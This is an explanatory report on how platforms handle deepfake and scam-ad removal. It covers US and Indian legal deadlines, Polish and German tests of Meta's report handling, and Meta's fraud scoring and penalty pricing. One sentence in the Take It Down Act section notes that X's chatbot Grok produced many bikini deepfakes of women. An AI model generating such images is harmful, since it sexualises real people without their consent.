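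The biggest difference between web hosts and ad platforms is who profits from the fake. The free hosts that Moore and Clayton tracked removed phishing sites after 24 to 53 hours on average, compared with 62 hours for phishing sites overall. Moore and Clayton thought ordinary hosts were more cautious because they did not want to disrupt a paying customer's service, and that customer was often the innocent owner of a hacked website. An ad platform has a more direct interest in leaving a fake up, because it earns money from the fake for as long as the ad runs.

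The person in the ad also has fewer places to turn than a bank does. If a bank's request to a web host fails, it can ask the company that registered the site's name to suspend the name, or get browsers to warn visitors away. Those steps can cut off the website behind a scam ad, but only the platform can remove the ad. Most of the test reports that CERT Polska sent to Meta from an ordinary user account failed. A victim's persistence may therefore achieve little unless ignoring the report has consequences for the platform.

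## Legal removal deadlines in the United States and India

The United States and India have both passed rules that make it risky for a platform to ignore certain reports. Since May 2026, US law has given platforms 48 hours to remove a nude or sexual image published without the consent of the person in it. Since February 2026, India has given them two or three hours, depending on who asks, and its rules also cover non-sexual impersonation. The US law does not cover scam ads, so a deepfake of Mark Carney promoting a fake investment could stay up for months without the platform breaking that law.

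### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. This provision took effect when President Trump signed the law on 19 May 2025. The act also requires platforms to remove such images at the request of the person shown, and platforms had a year to prepare for this requirement.

The Act covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images that were made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that sexualized deepfakes of people in bikinis or lingerie do not meet the definition. Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced large numbers of deepfakes of women in bikinis at the start of 2026.

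The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It does not apply to email or broadband providers, or to sites that mainly publish their own material, such as a newspaper with a comment section.

A valid request has four parts:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorized to act for them
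- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform confirm this
- contact details

A removal request under the Act is easier for a victim to make than a copyright notice, because she does not have to own the image or declare anything under penalty of perjury. The Act also does not require the platform to send her name and address to the person who posted the image, which X did with copyright complaints.

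After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any known identical copies. X did not find and remove such copies in the audit's trial run. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, tells platforms in its compliance guide that victims do not need to report duplicates and that the same 48-hour deadline applies to removing those duplicates.

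Platforms usually find copies by hashing, in which software computes a short code from an image and looks for files with a matching code. StopNCII, a shared system run by a British charity, computes the code on the victim's own device, so she doesn't have to upload the picture. Participating platforms can then block matching uploads. But Harlan, Jo and Crockett note in *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard white paper of June 2026, that an edited video will not match the original's code and that victims may have to submit several codes for altered pictures. Someone with an image generator can also make a new deepfake of the same woman in minutes. Because it is not an identical copy, she has to find it and send another request.

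The FTC can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. The Act does not give victims the right that copyright owners have to sue a platform, so the pressure on platforms depends on how often the FTC enforces the law.

Even full compliance would not make removal especially fast. The 48-hour limit is almost twice as long as X's slowest copyright removal in the audit, and a fast-spreading post may have reached most of its viewers by then. The Act can do more about images that would otherwise stay online for months or years. Pfefferkorn found that victims fear the pictures will appear whenever an employer or new partner looks them up, and removal on the second day can still prevent that.

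### Evidence that forms exist

Indicator looked for reporting forms on 16 services three times between 12 and 19 May 2026, the day the platform duties began. By the deadline it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on 15 of them. Apple's App Store, the exception, let users report an app for pornography but had no specific option for deepfakes. X, which had left up every image in the audit's nudity group, now had a menu option that named the Act.

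Some of the forms were hard to reach. On the social network Bluesky, users had to log in and look under "Adult content". On five of the 16 services, Indicator found no link that worked without an account, although two of the five promised one from 19 May. In its guide, the FTC asks platforms to give people without an account an easy way to send a request, because the Act protects them too. Victims who use a search engine may also miss the right form, because ads for paid removal services can push it down the results.

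Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search, so most of what they saw predates the deadline. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat each had several ways to report an image but did not explain whether one led to a faster review. Snapchat asked people to use both its app and its web form. One of its main categories was "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which poorly describes the situation of a woman who never took any. None of the platforms gave a clear date for a decision. X promised an answer after "a few days", which could easily mean more than 48 hours.

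TikTok and X both stated that they would hide a reported post from the feed of the person who reported it, but everyone else could still see it during the review. A victim who checks from her own account may therefore conclude that the image is gone and stop pursuing its removal. Hiding the image from her does not count as removal under the Act, so a platform that receives a valid request must still remove it within two days.

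### Evidence that images come down sooner

There is much less evidence on whether removal has become faster. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit of X under the new law, and doing so would be difficult. The Act protects identifiable individuals, so X could lawfully ignore a request from an invented woman. A volunteer could pose for the pictures instead, but if she had agreed to their publication, her request would contain a false statement. Researchers would probably have to track real victims' reports, perhaps through a helpline, or get the figures from the platforms.

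The platforms have figures on removal requests but do not have to publish them. Pfefferkorn asked them to report how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how many images they later restore. She expected a platform to publish its average removal time only if it was under 48 hours. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported the same week that all the major platforms had set up a removal process, but that advocates still could not tell how the platforms decided what to remove.

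A few older figures could serve as a baseline. According to Harlan and colleagues, Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. X counted 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024. Most of the other platforms in the white paper group these reports under broad categories such as "Sexual Content", which makes any change hard to see.

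*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the closest thing to a before-and-after study, tracked deepfake posting on three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. The study used activity in each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how many deepfakes users would have posted without either event. On all three forums, actual posting stayed at or above that estimate, and requests for new deepfakes also rose.

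Some of the increase may have come from MrDeepfakes users who needed a new forum, and the study cannot separate the effect of the site's closure from that of the law. The study is fair evidence that the threat of prosecution did not deter people on these forums. However, its data end almost eight months before the 48-hour removal limit took effect, so it cannot show whether the limit works.

### Enforcement so far

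The FTC's first public steps were warning letters sent in May 2026 to 12 websites that undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The letters alleged that the sites had no process for requesting removal. The FTC did not name the sites.

An official can spot a missing request form by visiting the platform's website, but late removal is harder to prove because usually only the victim and the platform know when the victim sent the request. The FTC's guide therefore tells platforms to give every request a number, and the agency opened a website where victims can report a platform that misses the deadline. The agency was still asking for such complaints in September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and does not appear to have brought a case against a platform.

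Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had announced a first conviction and a second case by mid-June 2026. The department had also obtained a warrant to seize two web domains used to publish sexual deepfakes. Seizing a domain can cut off access to a whole collection of images without a separate request for each. Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reports that a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison in September. The Act allows at most two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for one of a minor, but Strahler's crimes had many victims and included threats of violence.

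### India's two- and three-hour deadlines

India shortened its deadlines by amending its Information Technology Rules of 2021. The electronics ministry published the amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Platforms now have three hours to comply with an order from a court or the government, down from 36, according to Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026). The news explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) says the shorter limits apply to all content, although some news reports described the three-hour limit as a deadline for AI content.

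The two-hour limit is the one victims can use. The 2021 rules gave platforms 24 hours to act on a person's complaint about an image showing them nude or in a sexual act. The same deadline applied to complaints of impersonation, including "artificially morphed images" of the complainant. The amendments cut this deadline to two hours.

| | Content | Who can start the clock | Deadline | Risk to the platform |
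|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intimate images, real or fake | The person shown or a representative | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |
| India, personal complaint | Nude or sexual images and impersonation | The person shown or a representative | 2 hours | Loss of safe harbour |
| India, official order | Any unlawful content | A court or authorized official | 3 hours | Loss of safe harbour |

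SabrangIndia (2026) notes that the amendments tie the safe harbour more explicitly to active compliance.

The Indian rules cover impersonation, so an actor whose face appears in a fake investment ad can demand its removal within two hours. The Take It Down Act gives an American actor no such right. In September 2026, the FTC asked for public comment on platforms' role in impersonation scams, including whether to update a separate rule on the impersonation of government and businesses, according to Newsroom America.

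For scam ads, though, the Indian deadlines may start too late. A viewer who recognizes a fake cannot use the two-hour route without authorization from the person impersonated, who may not know about the ad, as Ben Fogle at first did not. The three-hour deadline starts only after an official finds the ad and issues an order, and by then a short ad booking may have ended. Taiwan has a 24-hour limit specifically for scam ads.

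The amendments also impose duties that apply without a report. Chambers explains that platforms must ask users to declare whether their content is synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label synthetic content. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that platforms have wider duties to detect unlawful material themselves. These measures could reduce exposure before anyone complains. But a scammer who hides an ad's real destination from reviewers is unlikely to declare that its video is fake, so the measures' effect depends largely on how well the technical checks work.

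### The case against short deadlines

Critics expect short deadlines to make platforms remove lawful content. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepts that publishing intimate images without consent does serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the immunity for mistaken removals encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never".

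A rough calculation shows how strong that incentive could be. Suppose a reviewer thinks a request has a 10% chance of being valid. If the FTC penalized every valid request that a platform missed, leaving the image up would cost the platform about $5,300 on average, while removing it would cost almost nothing. But if the FTC penalized only one missed request in 10,000, that average would fall to about 53 cents, and the platform would have little reason to remove the image or to hurry. Those who hope the Act will speed up removal and those who fear it will make platforms remove too much both assume that platforms take the threat of enforcement seriously.

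Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, to face few consequences under the law, and others to remove as much as they can to show that they are trying to comply. In a 2025 speech to Congress, Trump said he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

People could also make false requests, such as a man reporting a sex worker's consensual video to damage her income, or a campaigner reporting lawful pictures of transgender people. Unlike copyright law, the Take It Down Act has no penalty for false requests and does not require platforms to hear appeals. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of image abuse, called the removal process "highly susceptible to abuse", according to Harlan and colleagues.

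There are no figures yet on how many requests under the Act are false. Harlan and colleagues report that between October and December 2025, users appealed 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta later restored 750,000 of the items. These figures show that Meta makes many mistakes about nudity and that an appeals process can correct them. They don't show that most of Meta's nudity decisions are wrong, because people who think a removal was justified are less likely to appeal.

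Harlan and colleagues nevertheless want platforms to remove reported images immediately and check them afterwards. They argue that leaving a real victim's image online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful one. The argument is persuasive if the removal is temporary, which requires an appeals process. The Act doesn't include one, but platforms are free to offer it. The Act's immunity also covers only removals made in good faith, on the basis of facts that make the unlawful publication apparent.

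More time would not always lead to better decisions, because a reviewer who cannot tell from a picture whether the woman in it consented will not find out by looking at it longer. Extra time helps only if the platform uses it to ask the person who posted the picture, who might have a signed release. For most intimate images, the platform could remove the picture before asking.

These replies are weaker for India's three-hour limit, which applies to all unlawful content. Chambers raises concerns about due process, freedom of expression and whether platforms can comply. When a court orders a removal, a judge has already considered the case, and the platform needs little time to comply. But a government official may order the removal of a video that mocks a minister, and three hours leave the platform little time to get legal advice or hear from the person who made it.

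## What happened to scam ads reported in Poland and Germany

European Union law, unlike the American and Indian rules, does not give platforms a fixed number of hours to act on a report. In a test by investigators in Poland, Meta removed one in twelve reported scam ads. Investigators in Germany found that Meta took about 12 days on average to delete reported fake ads showing one well-known investor, and by then the ads had stopped running.

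### 122 reports from an ordinary account

From January to November 2024, CERT Polska reported 122 ads that it had judged fraudulent. It used a standard Facebook account, so its reports looked like any other user's. Meta removed 10 of the ads. It closed 106 of the reports with the message "We did not remove the ad" and never answered the other six.

A Polish minister cited these figures in August 2026, and many news outlets repeated them without a date, but CERT Polska had published them 21 months earlier (Bhatia, 2026, *Poland Wants Brussels to Fine Meta €250m*). CERT Polska kept sending reports from ordinary accounts in early 2025 and found that Meta still rejected most of them, but it did not publish a new count.

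A scam ad can stay up because the platform never noticed it or because the platform reviewed it and left it up. In the test, CERT Polska had already found the ads, so the results reflect only how Meta handled reports. Software that detected more scam ads would not have changed the 106 refusals, unless Meta also uses it to review reports. That is quite possible, and software that approved an ad once may well approve it again when a user reports it.

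The test does not show why Meta refused. CERT Polska blamed a shortage of Polish-speaking moderators, but it also found that Meta often went several weeks without blocking ads with openly pornographic pictures, which a reviewer can recognize without knowing Polish. Scammers also show reviewers different content from what users see, so a reviewer who followed an ad's link may have found nothing wrong.

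The test also does not show how quickly Meta removed the 10 ads or how many people saw the others. CERT Polska did not explain how it chose the 122 ads, and Meta might have removed more of them if other users had reported them too. The test had no comparison group of honest ads, so a platform that removed every reported ad would have scored perfectly, even if businesses could then take down competitors' ads by reporting them.

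Some of the refusals may have come from a timer that closes reports nobody has examined. CERT Polska (2025) describes several reports that it made on 19 February 2025 and that Meta closed on 26 February, exactly seven days later. The waiting times would probably vary more if reviewers were working through a queue.

CERT Polska also suspected that some of Meta's messages were wrong. In February 2025, a Facebook page called Gwen Erasmus ran fraudulent ads. Meta took down the ads but removed the page only after it ran them again in March. Yet reports from an ordinary account about related ads stayed unresolved. If Meta's messages are unreliable, it may have removed some of the 106 ads in the test after all. Users would still have reason to think that reporting is pointless, and might stop.

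### Five demands and Meta's answers

Soon after publishing the test, CERT Polska (2024) made five demands of Meta. Three months later, Meta had refused two and had not met the other three in the form CERT Polska wanted.

CERT Polska wanted a plan for detecting harmful content in Polish. Meta instead offered tools it was introducing worldwide, chiefly face-matching for celebrities who enrol and a programme that detects registered logos. CERT Polska called this a step in the right direction but said that many scam ads use neither a famous face nor a logo. Some name a sham investment platform, such as "Immediate Edge", and promise large profits. Others advertise a fictitious law firm that offers to recover money lost in earlier scams.

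On the demand for more Polish-speaking moderators, Meta gave no specific information.

CERT Polska also asked Meta to block users whose ads or posts had been marked as fraudulent several times. Meta replied that its strike system already restricts accounts after repeated violations. CERT Polska objects that strikes suit ordinary users, who may break a rule by mistake, but not pages that scammers create only to run fraudulent ads. These pages are usually short-lived, so a scammer may abandon one before it collects enough strikes.

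After sending CERT Polska many detailed questions about how its public list of dangerous websites works, Meta refused to use the list to block links automatically. It then announced a global list, run by an outside organization, that would help its moderators but not block anything automatically. Meta said the Polish list might become one of the sources, but made no commitment and gave no date.

A global company has some reason to be wary of letting national authorities decide which links it blocks, since a government could add its critics' websites. The Polish list carries less of that risk than most because anyone can inspect it, analysts check each address before adding it, and the law limits it to sites whose main purpose is to mislead people.

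The last demand concerned the Ad Library, where new ads can take up to 24 hours to appear. Meta announced no changes. It said that technical limits caused the delay and that it had not designed the Library for monitoring dangerous ads in real time.

In November 2024, while CERT Polska was asking for faster removal of scams, it posted a warning on Facebook with a link to its analysis of scam ads. The post soon disappeared from Facebook, as did news articles about the analysis. Users could later share the link again.

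### The report button and the priority form

Meta gave CERT Polska an escalation form. Other teams at NASK, the state research institute that houses CERT Polska, also use it. Meta's moderators prioritize reports sent through the form, but it is harder to use than the ordinary button because it requires the ad's exact link or identification number. When a member of the public sends only a screenshot or the address of the scam website, CERT Polska's staff have to look for the ad in the Ad Library. The 24-hour delay there therefore also slows down reports sent through the form.

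Meta's review time adds to that delay. According to *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and colleagues, 2026), a NASK review of how platforms answered its reports, Meta has 48 hours to consider a report sent through NASK's dedicated tool. An ad could take one day to appear in the Library and two more to get an answer, even if Meta kept to the limit. NASK's analysts cannot get links to ads in Facebook's "Sponsored" section, so they have to describe them in an email to Meta and cannot track what happens next.

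Google's ad library is slower still. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues put its delay at 48 to 72 hours, so a shorter-running ad may end before anyone can find it there. The library also has no keyword search, so users have to know the advertiser's name. In late 2025, YouTube showed deepfake ads in which Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, seemed to promote a national income programme. Many people who reported them to NASK could provide only a link to the video that followed the ad, or to YouTube's home page. NASK's analysts eventually obtained a direct link to one of the ads, and YouTube removed that ad.

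Reports of the same ad can have different outcomes depending on how they are made. In January 2026, a deepfake on Meta's platforms showed the Polish investor Sebastian Kulczyk promoting an investment platform, apparently from the studio of XYZ, a Polish news outlet. XYZ's *When automation fails* says that Meta quickly removed the ad after the newsroom contacted its team directly. In response to a report made through the ordinary button, an automated system found that the ad met Meta's standards. This is only one case, but the ad's content cannot explain the different outcomes, because it was the same ad.

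Jacek Kłosiński, a trainer with about 17,000 Instagram followers, told XYZ that he and his followers had repeatedly reported fake profiles in his name without success. The problem stopped when he paid for a verified profile. When he stopped paying as a test, it came back almost immediately.

Formal reports from experts can succeed almost every time. SecurityBrief UK reports that Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organization that investigates online manipulation, filed 1,476 formal reports covering 26,255 Facebook pages and recorded a removal rate of 99.8%, compared with 8% for the ads in CERT Polska's test. Decisions took 75.4 hours on average, which is too slow to stop an ad that runs for half a day, but removing a whole page also prevents it from running more ads.

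But experts can report only a fraction of the scams. NASK told XYZ that it had identified more than 12,000 scams and duplicates using the images of well-known people in a single month. Its disinformation centre sent Meta 9,094 reports in all of 2025, and not all of those concerned scams. CERT Polska told Meta that the form is useful for warning moderators about a new threat but cannot replace proper handling of users' reports.

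Reporting more ads at once may not help either. Investigate Europe's *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* quotes a researcher whose team found tens of thousands of ads featuring well-known people, including an AI-generated video of Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister. Meta often removed ads within days when the team reported a handful, but when the team sent larger batches, Meta stopped responding or replied that the material was unavailable.

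### How platforms answered NASK in 2025

NASK's disinformation centre reports material that its analysts think breaks a platform's rules or the law. The centre finds some of it through its own monitoring and receives some from citizens and public institutions. The reports cover political disinformation, false medical advice and fake accounts as well as scam ads. In 2025 the centre sent platforms 46,511 reports, with the following results.

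| Platform | Reports | Removed | Moderated | Rejected or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8,515 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Instagram | 379 | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Threads | 222 | 9% | 0% | 91% |
| TikTok | 1,768 | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| Google (YouTube and ads) | 1,624 | 9% | under 1% | 91% |
| X | 33,834 | 2% | 91% | 7% |

"Moderated" covers several outcomes, such as a warning label, a suspended account or the removal of part of a video. It also covers cases in which Meta removed a single ad but left the advertiser's profile active, so some of Facebook's 10% are scam ads that Meta removed. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues found that Meta removed individual ads of this kind fairly quickly. In early 2025 it blocked only a few of the profiles behind them, and only after NASK raised the matter with its contact at Meta.

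X looks like the most responsive platform in the table mainly because of the kind of content NASK reported to it. Most of the reports concerned networks of automated accounts, many of them linked to two covert influence campaigns, and X readily suspended these accounts. NASK's analysts think such accounts are easier to recognize than disinformation, which often takes knowledge of the language and context to identify. But in the last quarter of 2025, X rejected 80% of the 219 reports from citizens and institutions.

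Google's 91% rejection rate is also a poor measure of how it handles scam ads. NASK reported many YouTube videos with election disinformation, conspiracy theories or clairvoyants' predictions of war, and Google left most of them up. Google responded comparatively well to reports of ads that impersonated politicians or state institutions.

A fairer comparison comes from early 2025, when sellers offered a counterfeit version of mObywatel, the Polish government's digital identity app, on several platforms. TikTok removed 93 of the 105 items that NASK reported, and Instagram blocked 9 of 13 accounts. Discord, a chat platform where NASK had no contact person, rejected all 13 reports. The numbers for Instagram and Discord are small, but the content was similar, so they suggest that TikTok's high removal rate is not due only to easier cases.

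Removal rates also varied by type of violation. In the first quarter of 2025, platforms removed 58% of the accounts and other items that NASK reported for impersonating a person or institution, but only 20% of those reported for false information and 13% of those reported for manipulated content. Impersonation is easier to establish because a reviewer only has to check whether the account belongs to the person it names. Even so, platforms sometimes blocked one fake profile of Donald Tusk, the prime minister, and left up another.

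Platforms rejected 61% of reports in the first quarter and 16% in the last. Most of that improvement came from the large number of automated accounts on X. For reports from citizens and institutions, the rejection rate rose from 66% to 81% in the second quarter and then fell to 57% by the end of the year.

None of these figures shows how long a removal took. The platforms do not tell NASK when they handled a report, so its analysts have to check each item themselves. If a platform has not replied after two weeks, NASK counts the report as rejected.

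Meta disputes the criticism. It told XYZ that it takes reports from public institutions seriously and checks the content first against its own standards and then, if necessary, against local law. It also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half worldwide over 15 months. That could be because there were fewer scams or because users had given up on reporting them. Karol Bojke of CERT Polska told XYZ that his team saw no decline in Poland.

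### Twelve days to delete an ad that ran for hours

Fake investment ads often use the face of Frank Thelen, a German technology investor known from television. Leakshield, an agency that finds such ads for its clients and tries to get them deleted, calculated that Meta took about 12 days on average to act on its reports of ads with Thelen, according to heise online's *Fraudulent advertising*. Google was faster, but heise online gives no figure.

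Leakshield earns its money from removals, so it has an interest in showing that they are difficult. The article also does not state how many ads the average covers or whether a few very slow cases raised it, as they did for phishing sites.

Leakshield also found that the ads were active for only one to twelve hours. The 12-day removal latency is longer because it runs until Meta deletes the ad. An ad stops running when its booking ends or the scammer switches it off, but it remains in the Ad Library as inactive. If someone reported a 12-hour ad as soon as it appeared and Meta deleted it 12 days later, people would have stopped seeing the ad eleven and a half days before the deletion.

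Removing such an ad after one day instead of 12 would not have prevented any views, because Meta would have had to act within hours. But the delay can still help the scammer, because Meta records no violation until it has ruled on the ad. An advertiser who runs one 12-hour ad after another can show 24 of them before Meta decides on the first.

Leakshield found that scammers even reused the same image files in later ads. Meta could have caught these exact copies by hashing. Scammers could then have altered the images slightly to avoid detection, but they evidently didn't need to.

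NASK described the same pattern to XYZ. Ads with well-known faces run for a few hours, disappear and soon return, often slightly altered, and the largest campaigns consist of thousands of copies.

Scam ads' short runs also make removal rates hard to interpret. KommAustria, Austria's media regulator, searched for ads belonging to eight types of fraud and found that Meta had removed 62.4% of them by the time the regulator collected its data. The ads tended to be active for only a few days or even hours. The rate does not separate removals made during an ad's run from those made after it ended, so it does not show how many views Meta prevented.

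### Poland asks for a €250 million fine

Rafał Brzoska, the founder of the parcel company InPost, and his wife, the former television presenter Omenaa Mensah, have long complained about scam ads that use their faces. In 2024 Poland's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop showing ads with false reports of Mensah's death. In August 2026 Brzoska publicized a new fake that appeared to show police handcuffing him at home. Notes from Poland (2026) reports that almost 91,000 people signed his petition to fine platforms 150% of the revenue they earn from scam ads.

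The Polish government then asked Meta nine questions, including how long it takes to remove a reported ad. The Next Web's *Poland has asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250M* reports that the government sent them on 18 August and gave Meta seven days to reply. Meta replied that it did not seek to profit from fraudulent ads, and that between July 2025 and June 2026 it had removed 137,000 ads and 380,000 other items in Poland for breaking its rules on fraud, most of them before any user reported them.

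On 26 August, Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, announced that he had asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million, according to The Standard's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 million* (2026). His letter accused Meta of six violations of the Digital Services Act, Lauwereys (2026) reports in *Meta should be fined €250m for Facebook scam ads*. His evidence included CERT Polska's 2024 test.

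Meta's removal figures are consistent with that test. Meta may stop most scam ads on its own and still reject most users' reports, because the ads users report have already passed its checks. The figures also don't measure how long a reported ad stays up. The test doesn't show how Meta handled reports in 2026, but by then Meta had known about the problem for almost two years, because CERT Polska had published the results and discussed them with the company.

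Poland cannot impose the fine itself, because the Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms. The Commission already had a case open against Meta, and Bhatia quotes a spokesman as saying it would take the Polish evidence into account.

In 2026 the Warsaw Court of Appeal rejected Meta's defence that it was only a host and therefore not liable. The defence relies on the EU's safe harbour for companies that store other people's material without knowing that it is illegal. The Next Web dates the ruling to March, while Reuters' *Poland urges EU to fine Meta €250 million for scams* gives April.

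That protection fits ads less well than ordinary posts because Meta plays a larger part in distributing ads. If other Polish courts also reject the defence, people whose faces appear in scam ads will have a better chance of winning damages from Meta, whatever the Commission decides about the fine.

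## How Meta scores, charges and bans suspected scam advertisers

CERT Polska's test could not show why Meta left so many reported scam ads online, but internal Meta documents partly explain it. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described the documents in November and December 2025, in prize-winning articles available on the Pulitzer Prizes website. According to the articles, Meta's software could rate an advertiser as a probable fraudster and Meta would still sell it ads, often at a higher price.

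Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because they know the documents mainly through Reuters' quotations and summaries.

### How much scam ads earn

In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue that year, or about $16 billion. The estimate covered illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. A narrower estimate counted only "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta's users saw 15 billion of these ads a day, and the ads earned the company about $7 billion a year.

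Stone said the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but he would not give the new figure. Another Meta executive, David Agranovich, called the estimate misleading at a briefing in March 2026 and also gave no alternative, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Their objection applies less to the $7 billion estimate, which leaves out ads without clear signs of fraud.

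### A ban at 95% certainty

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned the advertiser only if that estimate reached 95%. If the estimate was lower but Meta still considered the advertiser a likely scammer, it charged them more. In the replies Reuters printed, Stone did not dispute the 95% figure.

Any threshold involves a trade-off between two mistakes. If Meta misses a scammer, the scammer can go on robbing people. If it bans an honest shop, the shop may lose its main source of customers. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, M the cost of missing a scammer and W the cost of a wrongful ban. Then:

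expected cost of leaving the advertiser alone = p × M

expected cost of a ban = (1 − p) × W

A ban is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, where p is the probability that the advertiser is a scammer, M is the harm from missing a scammer, and W is the harm from a wrongful ban. At the threshold the two sides are equal, so W/M = p/(1 − p). If a company sets its threshold at 95%, W/M is 0.95/0.05, or 19, which means it is treating one wrongful ban as being as bad as 19 missed scammers.

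If the software scores 1,000 advertisers at 80% each and its scores are accurate, 800 are scammers and 200 are honest. Under a 95% threshold, Meta bans none of them. The table shows how the decision depends on the weight given to a wrongful ban, where a missed scammer has a weight of 1.

| Cost of one wrongful ban | Threshold it implies | Cost of leaving all 1,000 | Cost of banning all 1,000 | Cheaper choice |
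|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 800 | 200 | Ban |
| 4 | 80% | 800 | 800 | Equal |
| 9 | 90% | 800 | 1,800 | Leave |
| 19 | 95% | 800 | 3,800 | Leave |

A ratio of 19 is hard to justify if the costs include what victims lose. If a wrongful ban costs an honest shop $1,000 in sales, the threshold implies that a missed scammer does only about $53 of harm. The call centres in the Qurium files typically took $250 from a victim in the first deposit alone. The ratio makes more sense if it reflects only Meta's own costs, because Meta loses an honest advertiser's spending when it wrongly bans one but does not bear the losses of victims like Judy Skene.

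The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate, but Reuters does not report how often advertisers scored at 80% turned out to be scammers. If only half of them were, banning all 1,000 would hurt 500 honest businesses. The calculation also assumes that Meta must either ban an advertiser or do nothing, when it could charge the advertiser more. If the higher price halved the harm a scammer did, a ban would prevent only the remaining half. The 95% threshold would then imply that banning an honest advertiser instead of charging it more was 9.5 times as bad as the full harm from a scammer, rather than 19 times.

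A high threshold also causes delay. Meta knows little about a new advertiser, so its software may need time to gather enough evidence. Suppose an advertiser starts with a score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is a scammer, and the threshold is 95%, or 19 to 1. If a warning sign, such as a user's complaint, is twice as common among scammers as among honest advertisers, each independent sign doubles the odds. The advertiser would cross the threshold only at the third sign, when the odds reach 32 to 1. Its ads would run until then, and a 12-hour campaign could be over before the third sign arrived.

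### Higher prices for suspected scammers

Advertisers on Meta's platforms compete for space in an auction. Under a policy Meta developed in 2024, a suspected scammer below the ban threshold has to pay more than other advertisers to win. Documents from that summer called these "penalty bids" a centrepiece of Meta's work against scams.

The higher price should reduce the number of people who see a scam ad, because the scammer either loses more auctions or runs out of budget sooner. In the exposure formula, the higher price lowers the views per hour, while a ban cuts the hours live. An ad charged the higher price stays up, and a person whose face appears in it would see no sign that Meta suspected anything. The 200 honest advertisers in the example above would also pay the higher price.

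How well the surcharge deters scammers depends on how much they earn per view. Reuters gives no figure for it, so suppose it doubles the price from two pence a view to four. An affiliate marketer who gets $1,000, or roughly £750, for each depositor breaks even at the lower price if one viewer in 37,500 deposits money, and at the higher price if one in 18,750 does. The surcharge would drive out campaigns between those two rates, but a deepfake that convinces more than one viewer in 18,750 to deposit would still make money.

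The surcharge also raises a conflict of interest, since Meta earns more from each scam ad that wins an auction. Stone replied that the aim was to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after Meta introduced the policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. But Stone was comparing the surcharge with doing nothing, and a ban at a lower threshold might have reduced scams further.

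In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers in the world, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta added the surcharge to the company's ad prices and kept it as a customer. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when. Reuters went to look for the company's headquarters and found that the listed address did not exist.

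### Eight flags or five hundred strikes

According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some big spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

Eight flags cost a scammer little money. Which? (2025), a British consumer organization, cites research by the media firm Fenimore Harper on an investment scam that used deepfakes of Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister. The advertisers spent more than £21,000 on over 250 ads in a month, or about £84 per ad. At that price, eight ads would cost about £670, which is less than an affiliate marketer's usual fee for recruiting one depositor.

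Slow decisions loosen the limit further. If Meta takes 12 days to rule on each report, as Leakshield found, a scammer who runs 12-hour ads back to back will have shown 31 of them by the eighth ruling, on day 15.5. This assumes that someone reports every ad as soon as it appears and that Meta upholds every report. In practice, users report only some ads and Meta rejects many reports, so an account could last much longer.

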